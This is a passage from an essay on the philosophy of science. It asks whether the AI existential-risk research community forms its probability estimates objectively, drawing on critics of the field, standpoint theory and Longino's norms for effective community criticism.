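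The field also probably no longer shares the assumption. When the paper came out, readers were already objecting that people in the community had often proposed stopping or regulating AI. The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 wanted ways to control the pace of development, which suggests they thought control was possible. The charge may have been fair to the best-known books of 2021, but it describes the people making estimates now much less accurately.

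### The cost of a false alarm

Climate scientists use the term *response risk* for the danger that a response to a threat will itself do harm. Cremer and Kemp believe the techno-utopian approach makes this danger especially high, because someone who thinks trillions of lives are at stake can justify almost anything. They cite the emergency powers the United States adopted within 45 days of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, which arose from fear of a sudden war. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after the researchers accounted for the severity of each disaster.

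Their main example from the field is Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might destroy civilisation by default. He suggests that preventing this could require worldwide surveillance, and imagines everyone wearing a tag fitted with cameras and microphones. His defenders say he is describing what would follow if the hypothesis were true, and that he discusses how despots could abuse such a system. Cremer and Kemp point out that he published the argument in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications. The defenders are right that he did not propose surveillance for the world as it is, but it is still reasonable to worry that an official would forget that the recommendation depends on the hypothesis being true.

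The historical cases are more troubling than the thought experiment, but governments were responsible for them, and Cremer and Kemp do not show that existential risk researchers have caused anything similar. The cases do show that false alarms can be harmful. This matters for inductive risk because a community that considers only the harm of missing a danger will set its threshold for action too low, though it would not follow that its probability estimates are too high.

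Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make a harsher criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that the same ideas now drive the race to build artificial general intelligence while AI companies harm marginalised people. Most of their criticism concerns what people fund and build, and a belief with ugly origins can still be true. Okruhlik's argument makes those origins somewhat relevant, since a field's origins can determine which rival hypotheses anyone develops. To use this argument against the estimates, a critic would have to name a hypothesis the field has neglected and work out how it would change them.

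### What the critics want instead

Cremer and Kemp propose four changes. Researchers should study the likelihood of extinction separately from whether it would be bad and what kind of society we should want. They should state their moral and empirical assumptions. They should adopt newer methods of risk assessment from climate science and disaster research. The field should also recruit people who think differently and submit its policy recommendations to citizens' assemblies or similar bodies.

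The first two would help even if every other criticism were wrong. Someone who rejects longtermism could then use a longtermist's estimate of the probability of extinction, and two forecasters who disagreed could see which assumption divided them. However, people can only state the assumptions they have noticed. Recruiting people who think differently is meant to expose the rest, and Cremer and Kemp expect it to make predictions more accurate as well as fairer. Citizens' assemblies would mainly help decide which risks are worth taking, because people's preferences can't determine how probable extinction is.

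In May 2023 the institutes where Cremer and Kemp had written their paper held a workshop on pluralism. Eighteen participants signed the resulting *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023), which Gideon Futerman of Oxford coordinated and mainly wrote. They included Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, and Florian Jehn, who later led the review of the field's literature. The signatories said that the field was not yet as pluralistic as it needed to be, and gave four reasons for pluralism. Evidence is scarce, so researchers should hedge by pursuing several approaches. Disagreement can produce ideas that nobody would have had alone. Broad coalitions are politically useful. Nobody can be sure which ethical theory is right, so the field should take several into account.

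Only the arguments about hedging and disagreement have much to do with accuracy. The signatories also admitted that pluralism would take time and money, require the most influential people to give up some power, and make the field slower to agree on its priorities.

Readers of the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* objected that it had no test for which kinds of diversity to seek. Several pointed out that conservatives are scarce in effective altruism, and one suspected that "diversity" meant recruiting more people from the left. The same reader complained that everyone already agrees some kinds of diversity are good and others bad, so a general call for more adds very little. Futerman acknowledged that the boundary is hard to draw, but thought this was no reason to give up.

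The objection is fair, but for probability estimates it can be partly answered by asking whether the people missing from the field would be likely to dispute an assumption on which the estimate depends. People trained in political science and peace studies, which the signatories listed among the neglected disciplines, would be likely to. They are more likely than most software engineers to know how often states have agreed to give up a weapon, and so whether it is reasonable to assume that nobody can stop AI.

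## What does standpoint theory claim about such a field?

Political scientists may spot a bad assumption about AI because of what they have studied. Standpoint theorists think people may also spot one because of how they live, especially if they live under somebody else's power. Standpoint theorists go further than people who simply want a more varied field, because they say whose experience the field most needs.

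### From factory workers to feminists

The theory began with Karl Marx and the Hungarian philosopher György Lukács, who argued that workers could understand capitalism better than capitalists could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the argument, workers had a reason to find out whose interests the system served, because it served them badly. They also did the work it depended on, so they knew from experience how it ran. But they still had to become conscious, together, of their role in the system, because factory work alone did not give them this understanding.

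Feminists later reworked the argument for women. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* names among them the sociologists Dorothy Smith and Patricia Hill Collins, the political philosopher Nancy Hartsock and the philosopher of science Sandra Harding. Hartsock pointed to the work of caring for a household. Women who do this work see unmet needs that men can ignore.

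Hartsock also borrowed a psychoanalytic account in which boys raised by their mothers grow up detached and controlling, while girls grow up attentive to other people. This account drew the sharpest criticism, because it seemed to attribute one way of thinking to all women. In 1986 Harding pointed out that the supposedly feminine traits closely matched those that advocates of a pan-African world view saw in African men as well as women.

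Collins started from black women's experience of racism and sexism together, and in 1986 she wrote about what sociologists could learn from the "outsider within". Bueter's examples are a poor woman who works for a rich family and a black scientist whose colleagues are mostly white. Such people have to understand a world that others run, but they also know another one, so they can compare the two.

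Harding turned these ideas into advice for researchers. Scientists traditionally try to be objective by keeping their values out of their work. Harding thought this too weak and proposed *strong objectivity* instead. Researchers should examine their own values, community and methods as critically as they examine their subject, and they should begin their research from the lives of marginalised people. An economist who began there might ask how paid employment depends on unpaid care. She would not have to be marginalised herself, though Bueter thinks being marginalised would often help a great deal.

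If AI forecasters took Harding's advice, which was not written about AI, they would say who pays them and what they would lose if the risk turned out to be small. They might also ask how an AI disaster would unfold for people whom companies and officials already ignore. Forecasters should probably disclose their interests whether or not marginalised people have any special insight.

In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Wylie (2003) tried to work out a defensible version of standpoint theory after two decades of argument over it. She found general agreement that the theory must avoid two ideas. One is essentialism, the view that a group such as women has a fixed nature that makes its members think alike. The other is automatic privilege, the view that oppressed people know better simply because they are oppressed. Wylie doubts that any standpoint theorist ever held either view.

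Wylie keeps the *inversion thesis*, that people whom a society marginalises may know some things better than people it favours. Whether they do depends on the subject, and she does not assume that gender always matters most or that a standpoint guarantees truth. She would trust people in a given position only as far as the evidence shows that they are reliable on the kind of question being asked, so anyone who applies her version of standpoint theory to AI has to produce that evidence.

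### A standpoint has to be achieved

Wylie also distinguishes a *social location* from a *standpoint*. Everyone has a social location, which is their place in a system of power. A standpoint is a critical understanding of such places and of how they affect what people know. According to the *achievement thesis*, people acquire a standpoint only through political or intellectual struggle, usually with others.

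In *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, Milanovich (2025) illustrates the difference with a case from the philosopher Briana Toole. Elsabeth, who uses a wheelchair, and Janie, who doesn't, have classes on the top floors of a college in Manhattan. Elsabeth has to wait for a lift, and then for someone to open a door that lacks an automatic button. When the college surveys its students about accessibility, Elsabeth lists specific improvements, while Janie says things seem fine to her.

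Elsabeth clearly knows more, but Milanovich thinks she doesn't yet have a standpoint. She learned about the doors by struggling with them, without having to ask how her position had shaped what she knew. She might develop a standpoint by joining trans students who also need a safe bathroom, or by realising that her shame about her body comes from other people's ideals.

A social location need not be a demographic category. Milanovich mentions overnight workers, who face many of the same difficulties in Seattle as in Kansas City, regardless of employer.

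The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright wants to drop the achievement thesis. He worries that educated people will decide in advance what a marginalised group ought to think, and then recognise a standpoint only in those members who agree. He would define the group's standpoint as whatever its affected members would choose in a hypothetical majority vote. To argue that such a vote would be well informed, he uses Condorcet's jury theorem. By this theorem, if 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority has about an 84% chance of being right.

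Milanovich replies that a majority can be wrong when a society has taught people falsehoods about themselves. They cite a woman in rural India who talks to her community about her husband's violence and comes to believe the violence is normal. Condorcet's theorem supports Milanovich, because if propaganda lowers each voter's chance of being right to 45%, the majority's chance drops to about 16%. Milanovich also denies that achieving a standpoint means adopting an approved opinion, since the analysis stays open to revision and fails if it doesn't fit the group's experience.

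This is a good reason not to define a standpoint as a majority opinion. But Bright's worry remains, because somebody still has to decide which dissenters have been misled and which have noticed a mistake. Critics add that the achievement thesis lets a theorist dismiss any counterexample.

If the thesis is right, the demographic figures for the AI existential-risk community don't measure how many of its members have a feminist standpoint. Women may or may not have one, and Tilton (2024) argues in *That's Above My Paygrade* that men can achieve one too. The field could therefore double its share of women without gaining any of the understanding that standpoint theorists value.

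### Two claims about AI

Elizabeth Anderson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a complete standpoint theory must specify seven things: which social location has an advantage in knowledge, which subjects the advantage covers, which feature of the location produces it, what justifies the claim to it, what kind of advantage it is, whose views it improves on, and how people gain access to it. Anderson gives the everyday example of car mechanics, whose practical experience makes them more reliable than car owners about what is wrong with a car. This experience does not make them more reliable about where the owner should drive.

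Her list helps to separate two possible claims about AI. One is that people harmed by automated decisions are better than others at seeing the failures of the institutions that use AI. The other is that these people are better at estimating the risk of extinction.

| What a theorist must specify | Seeing institutional failures | Estimating extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Social location | People with little power to contest automated decisions about them | The same people |
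| Scope | How a system fails, whom it hurts and how the institution responds | The probability that AI causes human extinction |
| Source | Repeated dealings with the system | Unclear; perhaps experience of powerful institutions |
| Ground | They encounter the errors and have a reason to find the cause | No direct experience, since nobody has lived through an extinction |
| Type of advantage | Noticing and explaining failures sooner | A more accurate probability |
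| Rival perspectives | Developers and officials | Forecasters and AI researchers |
| Mode of access | Comparing cases and investigating the institution | Unknown |

The claim about institutional failures is easy to illustrate with real cases. Stinson and Vlaad (2024), in *A feeling for the algorithm*, describe the body scanners at American airports. Before a traveller steps in, a staff member presses a pink or a blue button, and the machine compares the traveller's body with a standard female or male one. For many trans people, either button can set off an alert, which usually leads to a pat-down.

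Most travellers never notice the buttons. Trans travellers discovered the pattern by comparing their experiences, and they had to learn about the buttons from people who knew the security procedures. Learning how an institution works in this way is fairly close to what standpoint theorists mean by achievement.

However, people harmed by a system may be the first to find a fault and still may not know how common it is. A traveller knows that the scanner flagged her, but not how many people it wrongly flags each day or how many weapons it finds. She would need the operator's records to estimate those rates.

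The claim about extinction has problems with both its scope and its ground. Standpoint theorists usually claim an advantage on politically contested subjects connected with a group's subordination. A benefits claimant who has fought a computer's decision has learned about benefits offices and perhaps about computers. But extinction would kill her along with everyone who runs the office, and nothing in her experience resembles it. The community's forecasters have no experience of anything like extinction either, so this doesn't show that they are good at estimating the risk.

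Some peoples have lived through the destruction of most of their society, and their descendants may know a good deal about how such disasters unfold. But other people caused these disasters, and it is uncertain how much of that knowledge would apply to a disaster caused by an AI system, or to one that nobody survived.

Standpoint theory fits existential risks that people would survive, such as a permanent tyranny, much better than it fits extinction. People who have lived under domination may understand how rulers keep power, what makes resistance fail and which freedoms disappear early. They could reasonably claim some advantage in judging whether AI would make a tyranny last, though, like everyone else, they have not lived under one that had such tools.

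### How much of the risk is institutional?

Standpoint theorists' best reply is that before AI could cause extinction, companies would have to build a dangerous system, governments would have to allow it, and the people in charge would have to ignore or miss the warnings. Marginalised people may have good reason to understand how such institutions behave, because they suffer when institutions break promises, hide mistakes or put profit ahead of safety, and have usually had less choice than other people about dealing with those institutions.

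Suppose a forecaster uses the earlier four-step model and gives each step a 50% chance, which makes the risk about 6%. The first step is that companies build systems more capable than people, and the third is that the people responsible fail to stop them.

Someone who has spent years trying to make a large organisation admit its errors might persuade the forecaster that people in charge rarely act on warnings. If she raises the third step to 80%, her estimate becomes 10%. If she also becomes more pessimistic about whether companies will hold back, and raises the first step to 80%, her estimate becomes 16%. But another person may have seen a campaign force an organisation to change. If he persuades her to lower the third step to 20% and she leaves the first step at its original value, her estimate drops to 2.5%.

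Experience of institutions could change someone's estimate of the risk considerably, even if they learned little from it about how AI systems acquire their goals. Standpoint theorists have no general reason to expect the estimate to rise. Someone who has learned that powerful organisations are careless may expect a catastrophe, but someone who has seen them exaggerate what their products can do may doubt that they will ever build anything capable of causing one.

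It is also unclear how well people can generalise from the institutions they know. A tenant may be an expert on landlords, and a claimant on benefits offices. But a laboratory deciding whether to delay a new model, or a government deciding whether to trust a rival's promise to do the same, might behave quite differently from either. Outsiders see what these organisations do but seldom hear why. Bueter adds that oppression often deprives people of education and of the concepts they need to understand what happens to them.

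The idea of the outsider within may be more useful here. A junior safety researcher whose managers overrule her, or a contractor who labels training data and has no say in its use, could know how an AI company works and have little reason to flatter it. Neither needs to belong to an oppressed group in the wider society, and a well-paid researcher has other advantages. But Wylie's version leaves open which features of a person's position matter, and this kind of experience probably matters more than race or gender for judging how a laboratory handles warnings.

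The reply therefore shows only that people with such experience may correct an institutional assumption on which an estimate depends. Their own overall estimates would not necessarily be more accurate, because they would also have to judge the technical steps and turn everything they knew into a probability.

### Choosing whom to believe

Longino shared many of the standpoint theorists' criticisms of science, but argued in 1993 that they cannot say whose standpoint is privileged without reasoning in a circle. To identify the oppressed, a theorist needs an account of how power works in her society, and she develops that account from a standpoint of her own. If she trusts the account because her standpoint is privileged, she has assumed what she was trying to show. Any other reason for trusting it would justify the account without appealing to a privileged standpoint.

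Stinson and Vlaad give an example of this problem. An engineer at Google wrote a memo, later leaked, which argued that white, heterosexual, conservative men were marginalised at the company and that it should pay more attention to their views. Stinson and Vlaad think that such men may be mistaking discomfort for marginalisation. They may be right, but their answer depends on a view about who holds power that the engineer disputes. The same problem arises for AI risk, where few alignment researchers are conservative. A standpoint theorist would say that being rare in a research field is not the same as being subordinate in society. Someone who thinks conservatives *are* subordinate in the institutions that matter would not accept this.

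Even people who agree about power find it hard to know in advance which experience will matter. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw pointed out that inequalities combine in complicated ways, so women do not all experience sexism alike. Stinson and Vlaad give the example of the murders of trans women in the United States, which people often attribute to hostility towards trans women but some attribute to the oppression of sex workers. If the second explanation is right, an investigator who consulted only trans women with other jobs would have chosen the wrong experts.

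Wylie answers the circularity objection by treating reliability as something to investigate. We don't need a theory of society to discover that mechanics are good at diagnosing cars, because we can see whether the cars they repair run. Similarly, if trans travellers say that a scanner keeps flagging them, an official who doubts them can test the machine. Each side can recognise the result without first accepting the other's politics.

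That breaks the circle wherever people can check the answer. It doesn't help with human extinction, which has never happened, so nobody can check whether marginalised or privileged people forecast it better. Milanovich says that recognising beliefs distorted by oppression has to be a social activity, and that no position is free of distortion. This is sensible, but it gives forecasters no way to tell whose number to prefer. They could still check specific claims about institutions, such as how often companies have acted on their own staff's warnings.

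### Experience, identity and deference

The philosopher Lidal Dror doubts that oppression itself gives anyone a special advantage in knowledge. On his view, oppressed people tend to know more about the systems that oppress them only because they usually have more relevant experience and a stronger motive to understand those systems. Other people could in principle learn the same things, except perhaps what oppression feels like.

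Milanovich objects that Dror overlooks the difference between the knowledge people pick up from a social location and the understanding they get from a standpoint. But Milanovich's own example supports Dror. If Elsabeth hired a full-time assistant, even one who was not disabled, the assistant would run into the same doors and lifts and gradually learn to notice what Elsabeth notices.

Philosophers still disagree about what the advantage includes. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, ask whether oppressed people also have an emotional advantage. Dror's objection does little harm for estimates of AI risk, and it suggests a better way to recruit. An organiser who wants to know how institutions treat warnings can look for people who have given such warnings, whatever their identity. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* notes that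 social location could still serve as a proxy when we cannot observe what produces the advantage. But an organiser can often ask people what they have done, which reduces the need for a proxy.

Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a philosopher at Georgetown University, objects to how people apply standpoint theory. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, he recalls a journalist called Helen who offered him a story she had dropped because she did not know what it was like to be black. He flinched, though her motives were good. Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022) reports his view that deferring to marginalised people in this way caricatures them and gives too much power to elite members of their groups. He thinks such deference betrays the spirit of standpoint theory, which he regards as common sense.

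Táíwò's argument depends on who gets into the rooms where deference happens. He points out that access to a newsroom or a conference room is itself a social advantage, and that people often gain it through an earlier one. According to the College of the Holy Cross' *Being in the Room Privilege* (2022), the people most affected by injustice are disproportionately likely to be in prison, short of work, or among the 44% of the world's population without internet access. People in these situations are unlikely to be invited to a forecasting workshop.

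This is a serious problem for a field that recruits heavily from leading universities. Suppose a workshop on AI risk has one participant from a poor country, who studied at Oxford and now works for a think tank. If everyone else defers to her about how AI will affect the poor, they may learn what one successful graduate thinks while believing they have consulted millions of people. They will also stop arguing with her, so if she shares one of their assumptions, nobody will discover it.

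Táíwò's objection is compatible with consulting marginalised people by other means. Bright insists on finding out what members of a group actually say and do. A researcher could follow his advice by interviewing a broad sample of people who have challenged automated decisions, then checking their accounts against one another and against the institution's records. This would take more work than inviting a representative, but she would learn much more about how the institution behaves.

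### Mixed teams

Stinson and Vlaad come closest to applying standpoint theory to the AI field itself, though they write about the people who build AI, not about extinction or forecasting. They argue that diverse teams will produce better technology. They make this argument because they think arguments from fairness have failed to persuade engineers.

They first distinguish three meanings of "diverse", following the philosopher Daniel Steel and his colleagues. *Egalitarian* diversity is greatest when a team contains equal numbers from each group. *Normic* diversity depends on how far the members differ from a supposed norm, such as white men, so a team of only Asian women would score highly. *Representational* diversity requires a team to match some reference population. Someone who complains that too few AI researchers are women might therefore mean fewer than 50%, 100%, 52% (the general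 population) or 37% (the highest share that women have reached among computer science graduates).

Stinson and Vlaad's best-known example is an automatic soap dispenser that worked for a white man's hand but not for a black man's, until the black man held a white paper towel under it. A dark-skinned engineer might have discovered the fault by trying the machine on herself, as researchers often do. They accept that this is a weak general argument for diversity, since most AI does not involve detecting people by sight and no team could include every sort of user.

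Stinson and Vlaad's stronger argument concerns *emergent expertise*, their term for what people with different knowledge can work out together. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists learned the vocabulary of medical research and began to take part in its debates. Researchers wanted tightly controlled drug trials, while the activists wanted trials that made treatment widely available to people who were dying. Together they developed a more pragmatic kind of trial, which Stinson and Vlaad think neither group could have produced alone.

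A team that combines people with technical expertise and people with experience of the relevant social position also needs members who have enough of both to translate. All of them have to talk to one another. Stinson and Vlaad warn that engineers in AI may ignore people's experience unless those people also know a fair amount about the technology.

The most direct evidence Stinson and Vlaad cite is a 2020 field experiment by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, who asked programmers to develop an algorithm that avoided bias. The researchers found no evidence that women or members of racial minorities were less biased than other engineers, but different demographic groups had different biases. Stinson and Vlaad take this to show that standpoints are not automatic. However, we would expect the same result if no group had an advantage and each made its own mistakes. Suppose one group of forecasters estimates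 a risk 10 points too high and an equally large group estimates it 10 points too low. Averaging their estimates removes the error, although neither group knows more than the other. The experiment is therefore better evidence for including people from different groups than for trusting any one group.

AI forecasters could try something like the activists' approach by including someone on their team who has spent years contesting automated decisions and has learned enough about AI models to argue with the people who build them. If she and a modeller disagree about whether officials would act on a warning, they can look up how officials responded to earlier ones. But her experience with officials won't help them settle whether an AI system would develop goals of its own.

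## What makes a research community objective, and does this one qualify?

A modeller and someone who has fought automated decisions can correct each other only if they listen, change their minds when the other is right, and agree on how to tell who is right. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino makes similar demands of whole research fields. She holds that objectivity belongs to communities, and that how objective a community is depends on how it handles criticism.

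### From assumptions to communities

In the sixteenth century, astronomers failed to observe stellar parallax, the small yearly shift in a star's apparent position that a moving Earth should produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who believed the Earth stood still took this as evidence for their view, while those who believed it moved took it as evidence that the stars were very far away. Each side relied on a background assumption that logic could not rule out.

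Social values can enter science through such assumptions. Scientists have no mechanical way to remove the assumptions, so Longino concludes that they have no mechanical way to remove the values. A scientist can try to keep her own values out of her work, but she will miss the ones she doesn't know she has.

For Longino, therefore, justifying a hypothesis requires both testing it against data and having other people criticise the hypothesis, the data, the reasoning and the assumptions. On her definition, a claim is acceptable in a community at a given time if two conditions hold. The data available to the community must support the claim, given reasoning and assumptions that have survived criticism from as many perspectives as the community can reach. The community must also conduct its discussions in a way that makes criticism effective.

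A community that meets this definition may be good at catching one member's odd assumption and still never catch an assumption that all its members hold. Longino adds that the shared assumption may come out stronger, because it has survived a process that everyone knows is demanding. She calls a claim justified in a *narrow* sense if it has survived criticism from every perspective inside the community, and in a *broad* sense if it has also survived criticism from outside. Broad justification is hard to get, since the people who could notice a mistaken assumption may live far away or not have been born yet.

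### The four norms

Longino sets four conditions for effective criticism. The community needs *public venues* where critics can publish and others can find their work; Lee and Schunn give journals and conferences as examples. It also needs *uptake*, which means that members don't just listen to criticism but respond with new data or arguments and sometimes change their beliefs.

Members also need *shared public standards*, so that a critic can show that a claim fails by a standard its author accepts. These standards cover the aims, methods and ethics of research, and people can criticise them too. The last condition is *tempered equality of intellectual authority*. An argument should not gain force because its author is rich or well connected. The community may take ability and training into account, so a physicist may pay less attention to a stranger who claims to have built a perpetual-motion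 machine than to a colleague.

Rolin (2021) stresses that these norms apply to communities and institutions. No scientist can satisfy them alone, however honest she is, but a field full of stubborn people might satisfy them quite well if its members had to answer one another in public.

Longino says that members of a community may keep an assumption after a critic shows that it lacks firm support, provided it doesn't conflict with their data or their other commitments. But they have to admit that it could be wrong and become less confident in it. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk from AI at 30% if systems tend to acquire unintended goals as they become more capable, and at 2% if they don't. She reports 30% while nobody questions the tendency. If a critic persuades her that the tendency has only a 60% chance of being real, she should report about 19%. If her unexamined assumption had been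 reassuring, the same exercise would have raised her estimate.

Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that objectivity in Longino's account comes down to agreement about standards that depend on context. She thinks Longino's reason for wanting diverse investigators is good, but political rather than epistemic. Her objection has a fair answer in most sciences, because Longino also requires theories to fit what scientists observe, and a diverse group can agree on a theory and still see it fail. That answer is weaker for human extinction, because forecasters could follow all four norms, agree on a figure and be badly wrong, with no observation to correct them in time. Outsiders would know only that nobody had found an objection the forecasters couldn't answer.

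### If everyone is biased, why is some bias bad?

Feminist critics of science object to sexist bias, but many of them also want feminist values to inform research. If nobody can inquire without some bias, it is hard to see what is wrong with sexist bias in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the *paradox of bias*. "Bias" here means any leaning people bring to the evidence, whether or not it leads them into error.

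The philosopher Louise Antony accepts that we need biases, because the evidence always leaves too many theories open and we have to start somewhere. She thinks we should investigate which biases help and which mislead. For example, it helps if a doctor suspects common illnesses before rare ones, but it is dangerous if a doctor expects heart attacks in women to look like those in men. We can tell the difference by following up the doctors' patients.

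Longino offers a procedure that doesn't require anyone to know in advance which biases are good. If people with different biases have to answer to one another, they can identify and discard the bad biases, even though none of these people is unbiased.

Antony's method is hard to apply to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction, because there are no past cases on which to compare the records of optimists and pessimists. We could compare their records on related questions, such as what AI systems would be able to do by a certain date, but someone who forecasts technical progress well may still judge disasters badly. The field's estimates therefore depend more on Longino's procedure than a doctor's diagnoses do.

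### Must every viewpoint be admitted?

Longino's view that criticism from more perspectives makes a community more objective might seem to require including racists and company lobbyists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kristen Intemann and Dan Hicks claim that a community can be justified in excluding sexist standpoints or bad values on grounds of knowledge as well as decency. Intemann also argues that better values produce better theories, and anyone who agrees will expect to learn little from people with worse values. There is also a practical reason for exclusion, since women may well stop attending a seminar that keeps reopening the question of whether women can do mathematics.

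Excluding people with bad values is difficult because somebody has to decide which values are bad. Some critics of the AI existential-risk community find its values repugnant, and many of its members would say the same of people who look forward to AI replacing humanity. If each group excluded the others, each would be left with people who shared its assumptions.

Elizabeth Anderson has proposed a narrower test. She thinks the main danger of letting values into research is that people become dogmatic or believe what they wish were true. She would therefore let researchers rely on an assumption that reflects their values as long as they could still discover that those values rest on a mistake. For example, women scientists who test whether women can do mathematics presuppose their own competence, but they can still get an unwelcome answer if they let others check their calculations. By this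 test, a community could turn away someone who refuses to let any evidence count against their views, without first settling whose values are better. It would have to keep a conservative, a transhumanist or a critic of capitalism who was willing to be proved wrong.

Longino is also less permissive than she may sound. A community's standards limit what counts as relevant criticism, and she thinks two or three rival approaches may be enough. She advises people who dislike a theory's social consequences to develop an alternative that fits the evidence equally well. On this advice, someone who fears that high estimates of AI risk will lead governments to take emergency powers should produce a better estimate instead of dismissing the existing ones as propaganda.

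Pluralism is harder to accept in forecasting than in some other subjects. Longino has studied researchers who explain human behaviour by genes and others who explain it by social environment. They divide up the possible causes so differently that both accounts may be correct but incomplete, and nobody has to merge them. But forecasts of 1% and 50% are not partial descriptions of the same risk, and a government has to act as if the risk were either small or large.

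Longino mentions a similar case, the storage of nuclear waste. Engineers can't put off forever the question of how fast their materials will decay, but acting too soon on an estimate from a single framework could be catastrophic. She leaves it to others to say how an advisory panel should proceed, but says it must not assume there will be just one correct account. A panel on AI could at least commission estimates from people who start from different assumptions, and publish the whole range.

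### How the field produces its beliefs

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues published a study of how this field produces knowledge, which they had worked on at CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy. They used the idea of an *epistemic culture*, roughly the habits and institutions through which a group comes to treat something as known. They traced the field's founding ideas and then examined four areas where members develop those ideas and pass them on: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

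Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that the overlapping circles around effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". They found that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A student might join a university group, read the community's forums, follow their career advice into an AI company, and then use the same forums to keep up with safety research. Ahmed and her colleagues expect members to keep influencing what outsiders believe about AI, because members now work in industry, universities and policy organisations.

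Such a loop doesn't show that the beliefs are false, since medicine also recruits students, trains them, publishes their papers and gives them prizes. We also can't tell from the study whether this field is unusually closed, because its authors chose not to examine parallel communities in depth. But the loop does show why a shared assumption might last. Newcomers are the people most likely to question it, and many of them learned the subject from people who hold it.

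A shared outlook also has advantages. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, describes a workshop where Ahmed argued that ideological overlap had made the community enviably good at building a field and spreading information.

### Forums and journals

Anyone can read the forums where researchers in the field do much of their arguing. Many alignment researchers treat LessWrong as a meeting place, and some publish their findings there first. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* credits the forums with detailed, quick and good-faith discussion that traditional venues seldom offer. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the outlet that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers far too long given how quickly models change. Peer review in computer science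 also has serious faults. The work is hard and unpaid, and enough reviewers have handed it to ChatGPT that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, has publicly condemned the practice.

The AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, is easier to read than to join. It admits people who have gained the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. A job in alignment research is not sufficient. This rule keeps out cranks, but it also lets members decide who is qualified to criticise them.

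In 2023 David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, wrote that safety researchers outside universities tended to give three reasons for avoiding mainstream venues. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write papers for those venues, or they were busy and nobody wanted to write them. Longino would worry most about the first reason. Avoiding other specialists has caused at least one problem, according to Transformer. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers investigating the inner workings of models keep rediscovering existing methods.

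*Disciplined iconoclasm*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges effective altruists to publish more in academic journals, arguing that few experts who disagree with the movement about artificial general intelligence will spend time arguing on its forums. A commenter replied that people connected with effective altruism already publish a great deal and include most of the ten most prolific authors on global catastrophic risk. The post's author answered that papers on AI risk usually start from a probability of artificial general intelligence taken from a survey or forecast, and that few examine whether current methods can produce it at all.

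If the author is right, journal referees have mostly examined what follows from the assumption and left debate about the assumption itself to the forums. Good referees would be an improvement only if they came from outside the community. The post's author similarly said in the discussion that a journal open only to people already connected with effective altruism would probably be an echo chamber.

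AI companies pose a different problem because they control what their staff may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. Another former researcher there said it was much easier to make claims about how good AI would be than about its downsides. Transformer did not name either source, and both described only OpenAI. If the practice is common, outsiders who estimate the risk are missing some of the evidence for danger, and their estimates may be too low.

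### What happened to one critical paper

When Cremer and Kemp released their criticism of the techno-utopian approach at the end of 2021, Cremer also described on the Effective Altruism Forum how reviewers had responded to it. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, which was in its 28th version. Cremer and Kemp had chosen about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. Many reviewers disagreed respectfully and improved the arguments. Others accused Cremer and Kemp of bad intentions, and the pair lost friends, collaborators and mentors.

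Some reviewers told them that the criticism failed because the community was already diverse and welcomed dissent. According to Cremer, the same people then tried to stop the paper's publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders such as Open Philanthropy. She said she did not know whether their fear was justified. Members also thanked her privately for saying what they would not dare to write. This is one author's account, and it is hard to check because she doesn't name the people involved.

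The public response was much friendlier. One prominent member apologised for what the authors had been through and offered to help fund in-depth criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. A grantmaker promised the paper would not count against the authors in his decisions, and another commenter said whoever had warned them did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds said it wanted to fund critiques. Other readers criticised the paper itself. One thought it tried to cover too much and often asserted that objections existed without arguing for them.

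Readers also argued about what funders owe to critics. One commenter thought funders had a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong arguments that would do harm if people believed them. Several others objected, and one said that if this view were common in the community, it would support Cremer and Kemp's case.

The funders' promises do not fully answer Cremer's complaint. People withhold criticism because of what they expect a funder to do, and a rejected applicant often can't tell whether her opinions affected the decision. But the thread is hard to reconcile with the idea that the community ignores its critics, because members answered criticism at length and disagreed with one another as they did so.

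Some funders have gone further and offered money to critics. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which distributed money from a cryptocurrency exchange, announced a prize for arguments that would change its views about AI. This was an unusually direct offer of uptake. But the exchange went bankrupt that November, and the fund collapsed before it could judge the entries.

Longino's norm requires a community to make some changes in response to criticism, as well as answer it. Cremer asked the movement to break up its large funding bodies, protect whistle-blowers, make funding decisions transparent and bring in more academic fields. The field still depends heavily on a few donors for its funding.

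### Which claims count as well supported?

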